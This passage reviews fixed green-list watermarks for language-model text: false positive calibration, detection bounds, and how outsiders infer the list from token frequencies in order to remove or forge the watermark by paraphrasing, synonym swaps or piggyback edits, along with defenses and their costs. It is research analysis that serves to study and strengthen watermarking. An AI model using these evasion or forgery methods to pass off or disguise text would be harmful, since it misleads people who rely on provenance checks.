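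They tested the Unique detector more broadly, on 6,200 unwatermarked texts of varied length from four sources, with several random green lists. The false positive rates agreed well with the nominal ones. But the theory predicts this agreement on average over keys even if individual keys are badly off, so the test can't show whether they are. A result for a single key is also weak evidence. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 0.3% for Unigram-Watermark at a nominal 1%, but that is one text in 300, and another key could have had a much higher rate.

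### Calibrating the key

An owner can test keys before choosing one. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, did this for several watermarks with a context width of 2. They tried 50 keys on 100 unwatermarked texts each and kept the key whose p-values were closest to the uniform distribution that theory predicts. They then checked the chosen keys on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. They warn that even at a width of 2, a fixed key can shift the expected green share from 0.5 to, for example, 0.505, which is enough to make false positives common in very long texts. They excluded a width of 0 because they found that it "empirically breaks theoretical assumptions" and often led to degenerate text.

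The owner could also constrain how the vocabulary is split. Gloaguen and colleagues note that *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues, 2025) reports the same bias with image tokens and reduces it by stratification, which means splitting the vocabulary group by group so that each group gets its proper share of green. For text, the owner could pair tokens of similar frequency and make one of each pair green. This would probably remove much of the bias, but no pairing can suit every subject because word frequencies differ between them.

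The third option is to keep the key and raise the threshold until few enough unwatermarked texts are flagged. Gloaguen and colleagues reject this because, they argue, the right threshold would depend on the kind of text people submit, and the detector would come to resemble the classifiers that watermarking is meant to improve on. For a different watermark, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) set the threshold from a collection of unwatermarked texts and prove in *DenMark* that the false positive rate stays at or below the nominal one. The proof assumes that the tested text and the collection are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source, so a threshold that is right for news articles may be wrong for recipes, contracts or computer code.

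The objection is correct, but it's an argument against relying on calibration alone. Choosing a decent key and checking it on many kinds of text is clearly better than drawing one at random and trusting the formula. But this doesn't restore the claim by Zhao and colleagues that watermarks "essentially prove — rather than predict — the origin of the suspect text". With a fixed list, that holds only to the extent that the suspect text resembles the texts in the calibration set. Some writers are also more likely to be falsely flagged than others. Someone whose usual vocabulary is mostly green could trigger false alarms repeatedly, and submitting more samples of their writing would only strengthen the apparent evidence against them.

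### Missed texts

The opposite error is to miss a text that does carry the watermark. Theorem 3.5 in the paper by Zhao and colleagues bounds it under two assumptions about the model and the prompt. If both hold, the average z-score of a watermarked text is at least

$$\kappa\,(s-\gamma)\sqrt{\frac{n}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

where s is the share of green tokens that the watermark produces if they start with a share γ of the probability (88% at the default settings), and κ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for more predictable text. With κ near 1 and the default settings, this comes to 10.8 for 200 tokens.

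The first assumption is that the model's choices have high entropy on average, given everything written so far. Zhao and colleagues show why entropy must be measured given the earlier text, using a prompt that asks for one random token repeated over and over. Any token could appear at any given position, but the first token determines all the rest. The watermark can only raise the chance that the first token is green from 50% to 88%. The other 12% of texts contain no green tokens, and an all-green text is weak evidence of the watermark because a model without it would also produce all-green text half the time.

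The theorem measures predictability by the chance that two independent draws of the next token agree. At δ = 2 and γ = 0.5, this chance must average less than 21% for the theorem to guarantee anything, and no more than about 9% for it to guarantee an average score of 6 at 200 tokens. Real text is often more predictable than that. For the four candidate words after "Santa Barbara has nice", the chance is about 40%. A stronger version of the theorem bounds the probability of a miss directly, but it depends on a constant that the paper doesn't specify. This version also requires about 1,400 tokens for a 1% miss rate at κ = 0.5. The theorem therefore explains why detection improves with length and strength, but an owner can't use it to calculate how many texts the detector will miss.

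The second assumption, which Zhao and colleagues call "homophily", is that making green tokens more likely now does not make them less likely later. Their counterexample is a prompt that asks the model to pick a color at random, name it, and write a poem about it without using the name again. If the word "green" is on the green list, the watermark makes the model more likely to pick it, and the model must then avoid it for the rest of the poem. A more extreme prompt forbids the model to reuse any tokens it chose at the start. A strong watermark would then use up the green tokens early and leave mainly red ones. The assumption seems reasonable for ordinary writing, because models tend to repeat words.

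Measured detection at a threshold of 6 is much better than the theorem guarantees. On 200-token OpenGen texts, the detector caught 57.6% at δ = 1 and 99.8% at δ = 2. The low rate at δ = 1 is expected because the formula gives a score of only 6.5 even with κ = 1. The rate at δ = 2 also varied by model, with 94.3% for GPT2-XL and 97.4% for LLaMA-7B. Raising γ to 0.75 lowered detection on OpenGen to 82.0%. Text length also limits detection. With γ = 0.5, a text of 36 tokens or fewer can't score above 6 even if every token is green, and a text that is 88% green needs about 63 tokens to do so.

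Detection also suffers when the detector counts each distinct token once to control false positives. A word that recurs after different predecessors then counts only once with a fixed list (a context width of 0), but several times with a list that changes with the preceding token (a width of 1). Fernandez and colleagues tested both in 2023 on texts from Guanaco-7B, a chat model derived from LLaMA, with γ = 0.25, δ = 2 and one false positive allowed in 100,000. The detector caught 16% of watermarked texts with the fixed list and 41% with the changing one. The fixed list also did worse after they replaced 30% of the tokens at random (2% against 5%), and at δ = 4 without edits (70% against 88%).

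## Whether outsiders can infer the list

Because the green list is fixed, the watermark always favors the same tokens. An outsider who collects enough output can estimate which tokens these are by comparing token frequencies with those of ordinary text. That estimate helps the outsider remove the watermark, by changing a watermarked text so that the detector no longer flags it, or forge it, by making the detector flag a text that the watermarked model didn't write.

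### How fast the list leaks

If green tokens have half the probability at every step before watermarking, a watermark with δ = 2 multiplies each green token's probability by 2e²/(e² + 1), or 1.76, and each red token's by 2/(e² + 1), or 0.24. A token that would normally occur 20 times in 200,000 tokens then occurs about 35 times if it is green and 5 times if it is red. Such counts typically vary by about their square root (6 and 2 here), so the two cases hardly overlap.

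A word expected only once in a sample is harder to classify. It appears at least once in 83% of samples if it is green and in 21% if it is red. A word with an expected count of 0.05 is missing from more than 90% of samples whether it is green or red, so a sample provides almost no evidence of its color.

A small share of the vocabulary makes up most of any text. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. If a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens followed the law exactly, only about 900 of them would be expected to appear 20 or more times in a 200,000-token text. Those tokens would be 3% of the vocabulary but about two thirds of the text. An outsider can therefore know the color of most words on a page and still know very little about the list as a whole.

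*TANGO* (Arabi, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) proves that an outsider could in principle recover the full green list. With the preceding text held fixed, the watermark makes every green token more frequent and every red token less frequent, so ranking tokens by their change in frequency separates the two lists perfectly. But measuring that change requires unwatermarked text from the same model and the same contexts, which an outsider rarely has. If the outsider compares against human text instead, a green token looks red when the model without the watermark uses it less than 57% as often as people do, and a red token looks green when that model uses it more than 4.2 times as often as people do. Collecting more output doesn't correct these errors.

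Inferring a list that depends on the previous token takes far more data than inferring a fixed one. Each token is green after some words and red after others, so overall word frequencies barely change, and an outsider has to study each preceding token separately. If "the" makes up 5% of the text, collecting 200,000 tokens that follow it takes 4 million tokens of output. For a preceding word that occurs once in 10,000 tokens, it takes 2 billion. These figures somewhat overstate the protection, because an attacker can do useful damage by learning only the lists for common words. With a context width of 2, however, the outsider has to study each pair of preceding words separately, which takes even more data.

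Zhao and colleagues call this a tradeoff between robustness and learnability. Each extra token of context makes the lists harder to learn and each edit more damaging to the watermark. They leave analyzing the tradeoff rigorously to future work and argue for favoring robustness, partly based on their own attack.

### The developers' own attack

For that attack, they queried a watermarked LLaMA-13B 2,500 times and collected 0.7 million tokens. They labeled a token green if it was at least as frequent in this text as in a collection of human writing, and tried three such collections. They then replaced tokens on the estimated green list with red synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and ran the detector again.

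| List used for evasion | F1 of the list | Detection AUC | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 1.000 | 45 |
| Estimated from human answers to the same prompts | 0.755 | 0.940 | 189 |
| Estimated from general web text | 0.609 | 0.929 | 189 |
| Estimated from essays by non-native speakers | 0.463 | 1.000 | 125 |
| True list | – | 0.841 | 193 |

F1 combines two shares: how many of the tokens called green really are green, and how many of the green tokens the attacker found. Calling every token green would score 0.667, so only one of the three estimates beats that. (The ICLR version also prints true positive, false positive and false negative rates, but their headings must be wrong, because the true positive and false negative rates should add up to 1 and don't.)

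Zhao and colleagues conclude that an outsider can make non-trivial guesses about the list but can't be sure, and that evading detection is difficult even for someone who knows the whole list. The results don't really support the second conclusion. If both kinds of text had normally distributed scores with the same spread, an AUC of 0.841 would mean catching only about 18% of the edited texts at a 1% false positive rate. The attack was also crude. Many tokens have no synonym in WordNet, and a synonym chosen without regard to context often doesn't fit the sentence, which would explain why perplexity quadrupled.

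F1 may also be the wrong measure. The list estimated from web text had a much lower F1 than the list estimated from the same prompts, but it worked slightly better for evasion.

### A fluent attack with less data

Rastogi and Pruthi (2024), in *Revisiting the Robustness of Watermarking to Paraphrasing Attacks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with less than a third of the data. They assumed access only to the watermarked model's text, not to its weights or tokenizer. They estimated the green list by comparing 200,000 tokens generated by LLaMA-7B, at the same γ and δ, with a public collection of web pages. They then used the estimate to make DIPPER, the paraphrasing model that Zhao and colleagues had used without a list, avoid tokens believed to be green.

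The test used 500 texts of 200 tokens each, continued from Wikipedia articles. Detection is the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. Similarity is an automatic score of how much meaning survives, and earlier work treats 0.76 as the minimum.

| Rewriting | Detection | Median similarity | Median perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 1.00 | 14.5 |
| Mild, without the list | 88.7% | 0.95 | 11.3 |
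| Mild, with the estimated list | 3.2% | 0.87 | 11.6 |
| Strong, without the list | 62.8% | 0.90 | 10.5 |
| Strong, with the estimated list | 0.2% | 0.78 | 11.1 |

The mild setting is more informative, because a paraphraser that usually failed there almost always succeeded with the list, with little change in fluency and a moderate loss of meaning. At the strong setting, the median similarity is barely above the minimum, so many rewrites probably fell below that minimum.

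The two teams probably recovered lists of similar quality, though their headline figures differ. Rastogi and Pruthi report an F1 above 0.8, but they weight each token by how often it occurs in watermarked text. They say this weighted score is about 50% higher than the ordinary one, which puts their ordinary F1 around 0.55, close to the 0.609 that Zhao and colleagues got with web text. The ordinary score probably understates both results because it counts thousands of tokens that hardly ever appear. The weighted score is the relevant one for an attacker, since only tokens that occur in the text affect the detector's count.

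The two attacks also rewrite text differently. WordNet substitution keeps the sentence structure and tries to replace each green word with a red synonym. A paraphrasing model can restructure the sentence, so it can avoid a green token that has no synonym. The 2023 result therefore reflects a weak rewriting method, and the 2024 result is a much better guide to how much a stolen list helps an attacker.

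### Other attacks on the list

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev attacked several green-list watermarks in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024). For under $50, their attacker can query the watermarked model through its ordinary paid interface and build an approximate model of the secret rules. MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) gives success rates of roughly 80% for forgery and 85% for removal. These figures cover several watermarks, of which the fixed list should be among the easier to attack. Jovanović still told the magazine that watermarks are the most promising way to detect AI-generated content.

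Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Watermark Stealing With Mixed Integer Programming*, treated recovering the list as an optimization problem in which each token is either green or red. In their hardest setting, the attacker has no access to the detector and no information about the model's parameters or the watermarking scheme. They report stealing the list and removing the watermark in every setting, on OPT and LLaMA models. *MarkSec* (2026), an evaluation of attacks on watermarks, describes the data this attack requires as a collection of watermarked text and a collection of reference text. Gloaguen and colleagues cite the 2024 paper as showing that an outsider can reconstruct the fixed list almost exactly.

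Arabi and colleagues tested forgery on the diffusion model LLaDA. They compared token frequencies in 200 watermarked texts of at most 128 tokens each, which ranked a random green token above a random red one 82% of the time (an AUC of 0.817). With 25 texts, the AUC was 0.738. They then generated new text that favored the tokens they believed were green, and the detector accepted all of these forgeries at a threshold of 4.

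Their watermark was much stronger than the default, with a bias of δ = 5 and a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list. If green tokens start with a quarter of the probability, this bias makes each green token 3.9 times as likely and each red token 38 times less likely. That explains how about 25,000 tokens could reveal so much, and a watermark at δ = 2 would reveal the list more slowly. The success rate also depends on how strongly the forger biases its own model. In a separate test with a milder bias, 51% of forgeries passed at a 1% false positive rate, and 98% passed when the forger doubled the bias.

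### Forgery without the list

Some forgeries don't require any knowledge of the list. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, describe a "piggyback" attack, which they credit to Pang and colleagues (2024). Someone takes a genuine watermarked text and changes a few words so that it says something else. The argument behind it has three premises:

1. A robust detector still flags a watermarked text after a limited number of edits, whichever edits the editor chooses.
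2. Within that limit, an editor can reverse the meaning of a text. Adding "not" may take a single token, and changing a name or a drug dose takes only a few.
3. The detector's verdict depends on the tokens and the key, and it carries no information about which words the editor changed.

The detector will therefore flag some texts whose message the model never produced. A provider could then be blamed for a defamatory sentence or dangerous advice that someone else inserted.

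The argument is sound, and it applies to any watermark that tolerates edits chosen by an opponent, including undetectable watermarks. Its first premise is the definition of robustness. A provider can avoid the conclusion only by claiming that a positive result shows that much of the wording came from the model, not that the model made a particular statement. The fixed list makes the problem somewhat worse because it tolerates about twice as many edits as a watermark with a context width of 1.

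Piggybacking requires a genuine text that is already close to what the forger wants, but someone who knows the green list can use another model to produce a flagged text on any subject. A fixed list makes this second kind of forgery unusually easy, and Arabi and colleagues conclude that a provider who needs to prevent forgery can't use such a list.

### What the defenses cost

Arabi and colleagues recommend changing keys even for their own scheme, as Zhao and colleagues do for theirs, because it limits how much text an attacker can collect under one key. The detector must then test each text separately for every key that has been used. If the key changes daily, that means 365 tests per text after a year. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 1%, the threshold for a text without repeated words must rise from about 2.3 to about 4.0, so a 200-token text can survive 12 fewer well-chosen edits.

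In theory, the default threshold of 6 is already high enough to allow for that many tests. But a provider who draws hundreds of keys will get some that produce far too many false alarms.

Changing the list daily might not be enough either. The 200,000 tokens that Rastogi and Pruthi used amount to 1,000 short texts, which a paying customer could plausibly collect in a day. Even after the list changes, a forger can use the old one to produce text that appears to date from that period, as long as the detector still accepts the old key.

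Another option is to use several lists at once. *Autoregressive Images Watermarking through Lexical Biasing* (2025) does this for images that a model generates token by token. It uses 32 green lists, with each token green in the same number of them, and picks one list at random for each image. Averaged over many images, token frequencies then stay close to normal, and the paper reports that 32 lists were enough to stop attempts to estimate them. Lists that satisfy the conditions exactly are computationally hard to find and may not exist. The detector computes the green share under all 32 lists and takes the highest. Unwatermarked images therefore also score higher, and the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate rises from about 2.3 to 3.4. The same design should work for text, but an attacker who could tell which texts shared a list could again estimate that list.

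Making the list depend on context makes the watermark less robust to edits. After random replacement of 30% of the tokens, a fixed list keeps 70% of the expected surplus of green tokens, compared with 49% for a context width of 1 and 24% for a width of 3. *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) describes frequency comparison as effective for inferring both a fixed list and lists with a context width of 1, though more varied lists hinder it.

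Some designers have tried to avoid this drawback by choosing the list from the meaning of the preceding text, so that a paraphrase leaves the list nearly unchanged. Rastogi and Pruthi attacked one such watermark, SIR. Mild rewriting cut its detection rate from 93.3% to 45.5% when the attacker had no estimate of the green list, and to 7.3% when the attacker used one. SIR also produced nearly the same list in every context when the text differed in kind from its training data. A later design, Adaptive Text Watermark, lost only about 10% of its detection rate. A meaning-based list can therefore work, but only if the model that chooses it generalizes to unfamiliar text.

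TANGO, which Arabi and colleagues propose for diffusion models, places the watermark in pairs of tokens. A secret key assigns every token one of three colors. When the model fills in a position, the program favors a color determined by the key and the color of a token two places away. Because the favored color keeps changing, no token becomes much more frequent overall. The frequency comparison that recovered the fixed list did no better than chance against TANGO (AUC 0.504), and none of the resulting forgeries passed.

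An attacker can still learn something about TANGO by counting pairs of tokens. At the same bias, 51% of forgeries got past the fixed-list detector and 4% got past TANGO's, but doubling the bias raised TANGO's figure to 55%. TANGO also loses evidence when an edit changes either token of a pair or the distance between them. When 30% of the words in LLaDA's texts were deleted at random, TANGO's detector caught 68% of the texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 96% for the fixed list. After synonym replacement or word insertion, it came within eight percentage points of the fixed list. This looks like a good tradeoff for a provider worried mainly about forgery, although the evidence so far comes from TANGO's designers and from tests on two diffusion models.

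### Access to the detector

A provider can also keep the detector private. This matters more for a fixed list than for most watermarks, because anything an outsider learns about a token's color applies to every text. *SemStamp* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a competing watermark, notes that open access to the detector would let an outsider reconstruct the entire list.

Milis and colleagues measured how much different levels of detector access help an attacker, though they didn't test the fixed list. For the Kirchenbauer scheme, paraphrasing removed the watermark from 90.1% of texts without a detector, 96.1% with a detector that returned only yes or no, and 100% with one that returned a score for each token. Forgery by rephrasing succeeded 0.4%, 1.1% and 78.6% of the time, respectively. The yes-or-no detector therefore helped the attacker little, but this result probably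 doesn't carry over to a fixed list, because an attacker can combine yes-or-no results to learn which tokens in the whole vocabulary are green.

Keeping the green list secret means that anyone who wants to check a text depends on the provider to do it. It also doesn't block the main way of inferring the list, since Rastogi and Pruthi needed only the model's output.

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise with two keys, each guiding about half the tokens. The provider publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other private. Someone who uses the public detector to tamper with a text changes only the public half of the signal, and the provider can test for the imbalance. In their experiments, this test caught most of the strongest forgeries. If the two keys were fixed green lists, the public detector would presumably expose its list completely, so the provider would have to rely on the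 private one. Cryptographic signatures could in principle prevent forgery even with a public detector, but Milis and colleagues find no existing version that is robust, fast and publicly verifiable.

### Training the watermark into a model

A provider could also use this learnability. The 2023 survey reports that, with enough training data, a model can learn to produce most current watermarks, including the Kirchenbauer scheme, without any special program at generation time. This could matter for models with downloadable weights, because their users can leave out a separate watermarking step.

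A fixed list is probably easier to learn than thousands of changing ones, though the survey doesn't compare them. Because the watermark adds the same δ to the same logits at every step, a constant bias in the model's final layer can reproduce it exactly. But anyone who downloaded the model could easily find that bias, read the green list from it, and remove it.
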